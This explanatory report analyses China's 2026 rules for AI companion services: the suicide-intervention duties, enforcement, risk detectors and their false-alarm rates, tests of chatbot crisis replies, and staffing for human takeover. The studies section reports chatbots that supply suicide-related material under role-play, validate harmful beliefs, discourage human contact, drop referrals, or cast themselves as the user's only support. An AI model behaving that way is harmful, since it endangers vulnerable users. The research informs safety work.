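Article 12 requires providers to sign a service agreement with users and have them supply necessary information when they register, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. This requirement is not limited to minors and the elderly, so a 35-year-old with a virtual partner must also name a contact. Under the draft, the provider might have had no one to call for that user.

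The article does not require a provider to check that a phone number works or that its owner has agreed to be called, so a form that collects useless numbers could satisfy it. There is also no rule for people who opened their accounts before 15 July. A provider should still have enough reason to ask these users for a contact, because otherwise it will have nobody to contact when Article 13 requires it to.

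The same revision removed the draft's lower threshold for notifying elderly users' emergency contacts. Article 15 now requires guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings, and prompt action when elderly users ask for help. A 75-year-old who writes that she wishes she didn't exist has not necessarily asked for help, so the provider owes her what it owes any other user. On the narrower reading of the trigger, it must offer soothing words but need not notify her emergency contact.

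The changes for minors are also mixed. Article 14 keeps the most intimate kinds of companion characters away from them, and guardians can still receive alerts about safety risks. The draft required providers to support these alerts in real time, but neither translation of the final text contains the words "real time".

### Banned content, and who loses the service

Article 8 bans generating content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which should close the draft's possible loophole for such content when it harmed no one. Geopolitechs' English translation still says that the content harms users' health as a result, but City-Yuwa's Japanese translation treats encouraging suicide as an example of harmful content, so no one would have to show an injury first. The Chinese text, reproduced in Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), supports City-Yuwa's reading more naturally.

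A new item also bars providers from generating content for minors that could provoke extreme emotions or lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour. A story that presents self-harm as a way of coping might fall under this item even if it does not encourage self-harm.

A chatbot can also do damage without writing a sentence that a moderator would delete. For months it might agree with a user that nobody understands them and that nothing will improve. In a November 2026 column in Legal Daily, 陈姿含 describes the Measures as a move from regulating content to regulating relationships, because messages that each comply with the rules can add up to emotional manipulation. The item on suicide still regulates content, so the months of agreement would be easier to challenge under another item in Article 8, which forbids catering to users excessively in ways that induce dependence and damage their real relationships.

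The draft's bans covered users as well as providers. Article 8 covers only the provision of services, so a user who designs a character to urge others towards self-harm does not violate it, although the provider does if the character generates such content.

Article 24 has changed similarly. The measures it names, restricting functions and ending the service, now apply when the service has major security risks, rather than when a user does. A suicidal user's state of mind can therefore no longer be a reason under this article for closing their account, though they could still lose a companion if the whole service shut down. If a provider discovered that a software update had stopped its system from recognising statements of suicidal intent, Article 24 would require it to act, and suspending the character for everyone would be one way to comply. The article also allows measures other than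 the two it names, and it would be kinder to switch off the faulty version and have staff take over the conversations in the meantime.

### Assessments, app stores and fines

The main triggers for a security assessment are much the same as in the draft. A provider needs one when it launches a service or adds human-like functions, substantially changes its technology, or reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Risks to national security or the public interest also require an assessment, and cyberspace officials at provincial level or above can demand one. Small companies aren't exempt, because every launch requires an assessment regardless of user numbers.

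Crisis handling is one of the eight areas the assessment must cover. The provider has to assess how it identifies users in extreme situations, responds in an emergency and manages interventions. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that emotional dependence has no item of its own and enters only indirectly, through matters such as how long people use the service. That is a little surprising, since much of the public discussion of the Measures is about dependence.

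Provincial offices must review the reports in writing every year. If a provider skips a required assessment, the office must order it to do one by a deadline. Offices can also inspect companies on site. These checks depend heavily on what providers report about themselves. The Measures do not require anyone to publish the reports, or to disclose how many users a system flagged, how many of those flags were false alarms, or how often a provider reached a family.

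App stores provide a second check. Article 25 requires them to verify an app's security assessment and filings, and they can refuse to list an app that breaks the rules, warn users about it, suspend it or remove it. A store can therefore confirm that a company has assessed its crisis response, but the article does not require the store to test that response.

If a service has fairly serious risks, or an incident has happened, the authorities can summon the provider, as they summoned the operator of Zhumengdao in 2025.

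Article 30 sets out the penalties that apply where no existing statute or regulation provides one:

1. The authorities issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the breach. They may also make it stop registering new users.
2. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service. They may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000).
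3. If the case involves danger to people's lives or health and harm has actually resulted, they impose a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about US$15,000 to US$30,000).

In both translations, the smaller fine is optional and the larger one is mandatory. The penalty therefore depends partly on luck. Two companies might run the same faulty software and each miss a user's statement that they will kill themselves that night. If one user dies and the other survives, the first user's company faces a fine of at least 100,000 yuan, while the other company may receive only a warning. Article 30 also does not settle whether officials must show that the failure caused the death.

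Geopolitechs describes the approach as flexible at first and strict once serious harm has occurred. "Strict" seems too strong when the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan. Just Security reports that Doubao, the AI assistant of the technology company ByteDance, had around 345 million monthly users in March 2026. The fine would barely affect a company of that size. An order to stop the service, or removal from the app stores, would do far more damage. A small start-up might fear the fine too.

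### The largest assistants withdrew their custom characters

The most visible effect of the Measures was that AI assistants began withdrawing their custom characters before any penalty. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June. On 3 July, Doubao announced that it would do the same on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, and Alibaba's Qwen set the same date. Doubao's feature let users give an AI character a name, a role and a voice, including a clone of their own. The Chinese notices call the feature 智能体, usually translated as "agents", though elsewhere that word means AI that carries out tasks.

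Doubao's notice attributed the closure to an adjustment of product functions. The link to the Measures is hard to doubt, though it is inferred from the timing and from experts' comments. Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily that ordinary research and writing tools were never the target, but that platforms worried about characters that began as tools and became companions. With so many user-made characters to check, Zhang said, the platforms chose to close the feature. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that long-term memory and a fixed role can make users feel they are talking to a real person, which is consistent with Zhang's account. Neither expert named the suicide duties as a cause.

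ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. The duties in Article 13 clearly apply there, since the app exists for talking to characters, but someone who stayed with Doubao and confides in its general assistant may fall outside the rules. By withdrawing the characters, the companies probably reduced the number of conversations in which they have a legal duty to contact anyone. Some users may have moved to smaller apps, many of which kept running, according to Just Security.

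The withdrawal was painful for some users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, begins with Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend. Just Security describes people mourning characters they had modelled on dead relatives. These accounts are evidence of attachment, but they do not show how any company responds when a user talks of suicide. Doubao gave twelve days' notice, and after 15 October users could no longer view or recover the characters' data there. Article 20 requires providers to give notice before they end a service, but it sets no minimum period and does not require them to look out for users who might be at risk because of the loss.

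### What is known about crisis handling since July

The best evidence that providers have started to prepare is the information some companion apps require at sign-up. A reporter for the overseas edition of People's Daily tried several of these apps for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), published in August, and found that some, including EVE and MoMood, had made identity checks compulsory. Users who claimed to be adults had to enter a name, an identity card number and an emergency contact's mobile number. Article 12 thus seems to have changed what some companies collect from adults. It remains unknown whether any of them has called an emergency contact, how quickly it did so, or what it said.

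Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, warned in the same article that pop-ups and a switch to minor mode do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Yao said one also has to look at whether the platform can act effectively after it finds a risk. No reporter or regulator appears to have published a test of how well platforms do this for suicidal users since the Measures took effect. Such a test would be fairly easy to design, at least for the wording of replies, but the tester would have to warn the emergency contact beforehand.

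There is also no publicly reported penalty under the Measures for failing to respond to suicide or self-harm. This is weak evidence about how well companies behave, because the rules were less than five months old in early December 2026, officials may handle cases privately, and a family might not know that a provider had a duty to call them.

### Enforcement over minors and sexual content

Officials have been more active on other issues. In late April and early May, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested companion apps including EchoMe, Zhumengdao and 喵呜小手机. They found modes for minors that users could skip with one tap, unclear labels on AI content, and characters that made sexual remarks. The cyberspace office of Yuhang district in Hangzhou told the newspaper on 28 May that it had pressed for EchoMe's removal from app stores while the company corrected the problems. EchoMe had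 not returned by 21 July.

Zhumengdao, the app in the 2025 reports about a ten-year-old girl who hurt herself, now makes adults verify their identity. On 13 July it announced further work on protecting minors, reviewing content and labelling AI-generated text. The newspaper's account of that announcement does not mention crisis responses, an obvious question given the girl's case.

On 20 July the CAC publicised a national campaign whose targets included AI characters with harmful personas and suggestive or vulgar output. Tian Feng, a technology commentator, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the Shanghai cyberspace office had removed 14,000 custom characters in its own campaign. The newspaper does not say how many of those characters, if any, had encouraged self-harm. 喵呜小手机 had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including a 16-year-old girl.

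Age checks indirectly affect suicide intervention because they determine whom a provider will call. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), a report from a Guangzhou news outlet, describes a pupil in her last year of middle school who held three adult accounts and one minor's account on the same app. She used the adult accounts for romance plots and because they had no time limit. If she wrote on an adult account that she wanted to die, the provider would have to rely on whatever contact that account held, which might not be her parents.

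Maoxiang may have the same weakness. Just Security found that its privacy policy, updated on 15 July, said only that the app "may" require age verification. Children can also register with an adult's identity number or phone. Once minor mode is on, only four characters remain, all teachers or study helpers, according to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security. In mid-July, MoMood was offering minors English practice and a character for emotional counselling. A child might well disclose suicidal thoughts to a counselling character. The People's Daily article reports that nearly half of the pupils in the China Youth and Children Research Center's 2025 survey turned to AI when something was troubling them.

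### The standard that is supposed to fill the gaps

TC260 had earlier called for submissions, but the supporting standards had yet to be drafted on the day the Measures took effect. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily that the next steps included drafting these standards and more detailed supervisory measures. Zhang Linghan's complaint about the missing threshold came the following week.

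TC260 does not appear to have published a finished standard on crisis responses since then. Such a delay is not unusual for the CAC's rules. Until a standard exists, each provider has to decide for itself what the undefined terms mean, and provincial officials have no common benchmark for judging its assessment.

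## How can a chatbot recognise a user at risk, and what should it say?

The final Measures require providers to identify users at risk but do not prescribe a method. In practice, providers usually run a separate program alongside the chatbot that estimates how likely a user is to be in danger from what they write. If the estimate is high enough, the system changes the reply, shows a hotline number or alerts staff.

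### From a message to an action

The simplest check flags any message that contains a listed word, such as 自杀 (suicide). Keyword rules are fast and cheap, and staff can see at once which word set off a flag. But Chinese speakers often use 死 ("die") for emphasis, as in 笑死我了 ("I'm dying of laughter") or 累死了 ("dead tired"). A list that included 死 would flag many cheerful messages, and one that left it out would miss people who meant it literally. No list would catch a user who thanks his virtual partner and writes that she won't hear from him again.

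A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and gives each new message a score, for instance between 0 and 1. With enough examples it can learn that 笑死我了 is harmless. The classifier doesn't have to be large. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 520 calls to a psychological hotline in Hangzhou. It did better than larger models at recognising depressed mood and suicidal ideation in other calls. A model of that size needs little enough computing power to run on every message.

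A large language model can assess the whole conversation instead of a single message. The provider writes instructions that define what to look for, and the model returns its answer in a fixed format that other software can process. Deng and colleagues wrote instructions for judging whether each caller was depressed, had suicidal thoughts, had a plan, and needed urgent intervention. Because a large model takes more computing power than a classifier, a provider might run a classifier on everything and pass only the doubtful conversations to the large model.

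The system then converts the result into a risk level. Clinicians do this with scales such as the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used questionnaire that runs from a wish to be dead to an intention to act with a specific plan. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Singapore's media regulator, used five levels: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. Only four of the six experts consulted agreed with the definition of "early signs", while at least five accepted each of the other definitions. The "extreme emotions" in the Chinese rules are a similar category, so providers should expect their own experts to disagree about them.

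Finally, the provider sets a threshold, which is the score or level at which it acts, and chooses the action. A sensible provider would set several thresholds: a low one for a gentler reply, a higher one for giving a hotline number, and the highest for phoning a relative. Other actions fall in between. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI began passing conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The company said this model applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

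### How many alerts would be correct?

Every threshold produces some missed users and some false alarms (users flagged as at risk who are not). Three figures describe how a detector performs:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of users at risk whom the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of users not at risk whom the system leaves alone.
- **The share of alerts that are correct**, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged users who really are at risk.

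Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The share of correct alerts depends on both and on how common the danger is, so a detector that performs very well in a test can still produce mostly false alerts in use when few users are at risk.

The most useful estimate of how often chatbot users show signs of suicide risk still comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, a wider category. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. No AI company appears to have published a newer rate, and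 Chinese providers do not appear to have published any.

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, showed how far such a rate depends on definitions. They ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of them, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way. These figures cover mental health generally, not suicidal intent, but a provider could also shrink or inflate its count of suicidal users by changing the definition.

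Suppose, for illustration only, that a companion app has 1,000,000 weekly users and that OpenAI's 0.15% figure applies to them, so 1,500 show explicit signs and 998,500 do not. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows a week's results at two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk, flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
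| Users at risk, missed | 150 | 150 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 999 |
| All alerts | 11,335 | about 2,349 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 12% | about 57% |

At 99% specificity, only about one alert in eight is correct. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of users who are not at risk, but that group is so large that false alarms far outnumber correct alerts. Raising specificity to 99.9% removes nine in ten false alarms, but the system still misses 150 people at risk.

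The classifier McBain and colleagues built shows that real detectors may fall short of these figures. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, and 67% of its alerts were correct in the test sample. Those numbers imply that roughly one conversation in ten in the sample concerned mental health. A detector with the same error rates looking for 1,500 people among a million would flag more than 51,000 users, and fewer than 3% of its alerts would be correct.

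Detectors on companion apps might do better than the table suggests, because people go to these apps for comfort and the true rate of users at risk could be higher than ChatGPT's. If it were ten times as high, about 58% of alerts would be correct even at 99% specificity. But the table counts each user once, whereas many detectors check every message. If someone sends 100 harmless messages in a week and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. That assumes the errors are independent. They would actually cluster around certain users, such as people who write crime fiction, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged. A company that advertises 99.9% specificity should say whether the figure is per message or per user.

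Whether 12% is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. Showing ten thousand people a kind sentence they didn't need does very little harm, but phoning that many families unnecessarily would be serious. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms to find more of the people in danger.

### Fiction, hints and slow decline

Fiction makes it especially hard for companion apps to recognise users at risk, because many people use these apps for role-play. Someone writing a tragic scene with an AI character may type the same sentence as a user who means it about their own life. A person in danger may also use a story to say what they can't say directly.

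Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most helped too readily with suicide-related creative writing and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the troubling material. A keyword check for a hotline number would pass those replies. In a role-play, it would be better for the chatbot to drop the character briefly and ask whether the user is talking about themselves.

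Idioms mostly cause false alarms, while indirect statements cause chatbots to miss users at risk. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models could respond appropriately when a user mentioned suicide explicitly but often failed to recognise a hint. The company Mpathic tested six major models with clinician-designed scenarios. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but still struggled when risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation.

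Some users reach a crisis gradually, so a detector that checks one message at a time may never find a message bad enough to flag. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinicians seeing a minority of chatbot users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

Reading more of the conversation helps, but models can become less accurate as it grows longer. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 language models and eight clinicians classified 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without. The statements were inserted up to 200 turns into psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of statements with suicidal ideation that were detected and the share of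 alerts that were correct. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Every family of models got worse as the conversations grew longer, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

Repeating the instructions restored most of the accuracy that the models had lost in the therapy transcripts, but it helped much less when the earlier conversation was adversarial. This supports using a separate detector that receives fresh instructions at each check, because a model that has played a virtual boyfriend for 200 turns probably shouldn't be relied on to detect risk.

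Some warning signs appear in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. A Chinese provider that copied the idea would be keeping notes on its users' mental health, and would have to reconcile them with the Article 13 duty to protect privacy while identifying risk.

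### Models and hotline operators

The best evidence on detection in Chinese comes from 540 calls made to the Hangzhou hotline in 2023, half of them high-risk. Deng and colleagues gave the transcripts to 64 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao. Two trained operators also assessed the transcripts, 270 each, without hearing the recordings. The models reached F1 scores of 0.907 for overall risk, 0.880 for suicidal ideation, 0.779 for identifying a plan and, at best, 0.709 for mood. They matched or beat the operators on risk and plans, but the operators were better at recognising ideation and mood. The models probably found mood hardest in part because a transcript loses the caller's tone of voice.

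These results are strong evidence that software can recognise a suicidal person in Chinese, and current models would probably do better than the ones tested, which are more than a year old. But the callers had telephoned a hotline to ask for help, and their transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. A companion app may have to decide from one line in the middle of a romantic story. And because the researchers made half of their sample high-risk, the scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms the same models would raise among ordinary users.

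### How Chinese chatbots have answered

Early tests of Chinese chatbots' replies were encouraging but small. In September 2025 a researcher at the China Media Project put eleven questions in Chinese and English to the public versions of DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5. The questions began innocently and grew steadily more worrying. All three chatbots advised the user to seek professional help or talk to someone they trusted, and listed hotlines in China or the United States. In English, however, DeepSeek and Ernie gave dangerous information that they had withheld in Chinese, though with warnings.

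The companies may deserve more credit for this than the regulator does. The China Media Project also looked at the sample test questions that accompany the CAC's safety standard for generative AI. Their section on physical and mental health dealt overwhelmingly with health disinformation and had no questions about suicide.

The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke described a similar test in *The AI suicide problem knows no borders* in October 2025. DeepSeek kept urging a call to a hotline, even when the requests were less direct. When told that the user didn't want to speak to anyone, it stressed that it was an AI without real emotions and suggested a relative, an old friend or a doctor. Thorbecke called the experiment "purely anecdotal" and noted that a real user might talk to a chatbot for months, which could wear down its safeguards. Thorbecke also warned against reading much into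 the lack of Chinese court cases, since China's controlled media might not report them.

More systematic work at first supported the good impression. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) scored five models' replies to messages like those people send in a mental health crisis. DeepSeek v3.2 was among the strongest, and the American model Grok 4 Fast did worst. Fewer than 1% of DeepSeek's replies were harmful in every category except self-harm, where the rate was 1.92%.

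A good first reply does not reliably predict a good second one. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, using 2,550 scripted conversations in English. Each simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The study counted any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation as a referral. Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply.

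After the first refusal, the chatbots' behaviour varied widely. The table gives results for the four Chinese models and for the most and least persistent of the 17.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Referred again after the change of subject (% of conversations) | Asked about safety while the user was refusing help (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (most persistent) | 99.3 | 99.3 | 2.0 |
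| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13.3 | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 87.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (least persistent) | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to the subject of outside help less often than any other chatbot. This contrasts with Thorbecke's experience of DeepSeek a year earlier, but the tests differed in too many ways to show a decline. Nepal and colleagues used a newer model and a fixed script, and they connected directly to the model, without any safeguards that the consumer app might add. They did find a decline in all five pairs of consecutive versions of the same chatbot that they could compare, none of them Chinese, with the newer version ceasing to raise outside help sooner.

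Repeating a referral more persistently isn't obviously better. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but rarely suggested anyone else to talk to. More worryingly, chatbots that stopped referring users elsewhere sooner tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support, which is the role that companion apps sell.

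### Companion apps are a harder test

Most of these studies tested general assistants, which may fall outside the final Measures. Liao and colleagues compared general assistants with companion apps, using 960 conversations of 20 turns each. An AI model played six types of user, from teenagers to an elderly person, at the stage of either suicidal thoughts or explicit planning. The companions were Replika and three Character.AI characters, and the general assistants were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

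A second AI model looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human connection or taking the place of professional care. It found an average of 15.1 instances per conversation in the companion apps and 5.0 in the general assistants. Grok was about as bad as the companion apps, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.1 and 1.4. The researchers deliberately chose one hostile Character.AI character, but that doesn't explain the gap, since every companion configuration averaged at least 12. The exact counts may be unreliable, because the six experts checked the definitions of the behaviours but not how the second model applied them.

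No Chinese companion app was in the study, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Maoxiang or Xingye. Good results for the model underneath such an app would not show that the app itself is safe. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five American models on 30 suicide-related questions, asking each model every question 100 times through its public website and 100 times through the application programming interface (API) that other developers use. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models gave specific information in 4.6% of replies on the websites and 24.8% through the API. A start-up that builds a virtual partner on another company's model therefore can't assume that it gets the website's safeguards too.

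Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports a test of 29 apps marketed as mental health support, none of which responded adequately as the suicidal risk escalated.

### What clinicians recommend

Guidance on what a chatbot should say draws heavily on programmes that teach ordinary people to help someone in a crisis. One of them, Question, Persuade, Refer, teaches people to ask openly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to someone who can give it. The scoring guide in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) gives its highest marks to a compassionate reply that acknowledges the distress, checks whether the user is safe, lists accurate local crisis lines, encourages professional help, asks about a crisis plan and follows up later. Nepal and colleagues add that a chatbot should admit its limits compared with human help, ask what is keeping the user from seeking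 that help, and persist more when the danger is greater.

In an invented example, a 35-year-old writes, "Sometimes I wish I just didn't exist." The chatbot might acknowledge that this sounds painful, then ask plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide. If the user says yes, it would ask whether they are in danger now, give a number to call, and suggest a particular person who could be with them. If the user says no, it could ask what has been happening. Either way, the user gets a response to what they wrote, and the provider learns which of its risk levels applies.

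When a user shows extreme emotions, Article 13 requires only soothing words and encouragement to seek help. A chatbot could provide both without finding out whether the person was in danger, but if it never asks, the provider will find it harder to recognise when it must contact someone.

When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Given this disagreement, a Chinese standard could reasonably require basics such as a correct hotline number and a question about the user's safety, but it would be unwise to prescribe a single ideal reply.

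### What preset text does well and badly

The draft required preset replies when users showed high-risk tendencies. A psychologist can check the wording of these replies in advance, and an inspector can read one in a minute. A preset reply also appears immediately, gives the right telephone number every time, and stays the same however long the user has been talking to a character.

But giving the same number again will not help someone who explains that they called a hotline last week and nobody answered. If the message replaces the conversation, the user may also feel that the chatbot has backed away at the mention of suicide. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes research in which a chatbot backed away without any preset text, and treats withdrawal as a failure in itself that is harder to notice than openly harmful advice.

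The obvious solution is for the app to display a fixed panel of telephone numbers while the model writes a reply to the person's own words. Neither version of the Chinese rules seems to prevent this. The provider would still have to check the model's reply, since Transluce's results show that a message of concern can appear next to something harmful.

### Do crisis referrals lead people to seek help?

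People at risk of suicide often do not seek help, even when they are directed to it. Nepal and colleagues summarise earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line information while searching online about suicide went on to call. Many patients discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis do not attend follow-up appointments. Programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes towards it but have not, on average, made them more likely to do it. Psychologists also describe "help negation", in which people with worse symptoms are usually less willing to look for help.

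Refusal is a normal response to a referral, and a chatbot should be ready for it. The most neglected step is asking why. Of the 8,818 replies in which chatbots urged a refusing user to get outside help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping them. A student might refuse because she believes a hotline will inform her school, and repeating the number does nothing about that fear. If the chatbot asks for her reason, it can suggest that she check with the hotline before giving her name, or help her think of someone else she trusts, such as an aunt. Nobody has tested which kinds of continued conversation work best, so we don't yet know whether asking such questions gets more people to call.

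For users in mainland China, the obvious number to give is 12356, which the National Health Commission introduced in 2025 as a single national number for psychological support. It connects callers to local hotlines. Before that, a chatbot had to choose among many local numbers, and a preset message could easily send someone in Chengdu to a service in Beijing. If a user's life is in immediate danger, the reply should also give 120 for an ambulance and 110 for the police.

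Article 13 does not require a provider to mention the 12356 hotline, so a vague suggestion to "seek professional help" may be enough to comply. Foreign chatbots don't always name a specific helpline either. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT names one for users in the United States and Britain and sends people elsewhere to an international directory of helplines.

Unlike a panel of text, a hotline lets the user talk to a trained operator. Calls in the Hangzhou study lasted 33 minutes on average, and an operator assessed the caller's risk during each one. But the user has to make the call. If they close the panel, hotline staff won't know about them, and the provider usually can't tell whether they called. Hotlines could find out how much difference the referrals make by asking callers where they got the number, but no Chinese service appears to have published such figures.

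## What would it take for a person to take over the conversation?

Human takeover, as the draft described it, would have brought a staff member into the conversation the user was already having, whereas a hotline can only help a user who calls it. The final Measures do not require takeover, but a provider may still choose it as one of its "necessary measures". The provider would then have to decide everything the draft left unspecified.

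### From the alert to the follow-up

The draft set no deadline for a person to take over the conversation and did not specify when staff had to be available. If a 35-year-old wrote "I'm going to kill myself tonight" to a virtual partner at 3 a.m. and the software raised an alert, a staff member who joined at nine the next morning would have satisfied the draft's literal wording. Article 8 came closest to requiring night staff. It required staffing to suit the product and its users, so a regulator could have argued that an app people use at night needs staff at night.

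A sensible provider would have a person check each alert before anyone joins the conversation, since most alerts are likely to be false. The draft did not mention such a check but seems to allow it, because the duty to take over began when the provider found explicit intent, and a provider has hardly found that until someone has ruled out that the message was a line from a story. But the check would reduce privacy, since staff would read the intimate conversations of many people who were never in danger. Article 14 required encryption, access controls and security audits for conversation data. These measures would have limited who could open a chat, but not how much of it they read.

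The user then needs to know that a person has taken over, but the draft had no rule on announcing this and did not require the user's consent. Article 18 did require providers of "emotional companionship services" to stop the service promptly when a user asked to exit, whether with a button or a keyword. But Article 11 required a person to take over and made no exception for users who objected, so a user who wanted to keep talking to the virtual partner instead of a stranger could apparently refuse the person only by giving up the AI too.

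A staff member who takes over a conversation needs to know what the user and the AI character have been writing, whether there were earlier warning signs, how old the user is, and whom the provider can call. The character's messages matter because the user may be reacting to them. The draft did not specify any of this. Article 14 also made it harder to hand the conversation to outsiders, because it barred providers from giving conversation data to third parties without explicit consent, unless the law provided otherwise. A contractor working on the provider's instructions might not have counted as a third party, but a hospital hotline running its own service probably would have. A provider that wanted such a hotline to handle its takeovers would have been wise to get users' consent when they registered.

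The draft set no qualifications for the person who took over the conversation. Article 31 may even have discouraged providers from using qualified people. It required providers in professional fields such as health care to follow those fields' rules too, but did not settle whether talking to a suicidal user counted as health care. A company that employed psychologists was more likely to face that question than one that used content moderators. Chinese hotlines offer a more sensible model. *A safe space on the line* (Meng and Liu, 2025) describes an operator in Zhengzhou, Wu Hengqian, who brought a crisis intervention expert into a call when the caller spoke of suicide. A provider could likewise staff every shift with trained generalists who can call in a specialist.

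Some conversations will require an ambulance or the police, but the draft did not require providers to call either. Boys Town's *More People Are Reaching Out Before the Point of Crisis* (2026) gives some indication of how often this happens. Between January and July 2026, counsellors at this American hotline handled 12,526 contacts involving suicidal ideation and 208 in which a suicide attempt was in progress, or about one for every 60. To send help, staff must know where the user is. A companion app may hold a user's name and phone number but not their current location, so staff would have to ask, or the provider would need an arrangement with the police for tracing users quickly.

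After a takeover, someone should contact the user again, perhaps the next day, and the provider should keep a record of what happened. The draft did not require a follow-up. It required providers to keep logs in line with the law, but Article 14 also let users delete their chat history, without specifying whether that included messages from a takeover. A user might delete the conversation that staff would need next time. A short separate note would solve this, provided the user knew about it.

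Even this ordinary sequence requires many decisions, which supports Geopolitechs' view that the draft's provisions for high-risk users would be extremely difficult to turn into concrete compliance measures. Most of the decisions cost little, and the main expense is staffing.

### How many staff?

In the earlier illustration, a hypothetical app had a million weekly users and a detector that produced 11,335 alerts a week, of which 1,350 concerned users who really were at risk. If each alert led to a 45-minute conversation, staff would spend about 8,500 hours a week on them. If each person spent 30 hours a week on these conversations, the provider would need about 283 people.

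Checking each alert for five minutes first changes the result substantially. The checks take about 945 hours, and talking for 45 minutes to each of the 1,350 users at risk takes about 1,013, for a total of just under 2,000 hours, or 65 people. The next table shows how much that number changes when one assumption is different. Every row after the first includes the five-minute check.

| Assumption | Staff needed |
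|---|---|
| No check; every alert gets 45 minutes | 283 |
| Five-minute check, then 45 minutes for each user at risk | 65 |
| Conversations of 33 minutes instead of 45 | 56 |
| Conversations of 90 minutes instead of 45 | 99 |
| Specificity of 99.9% instead of 99% | 40 |
| Ten times as many users at risk | 402 |

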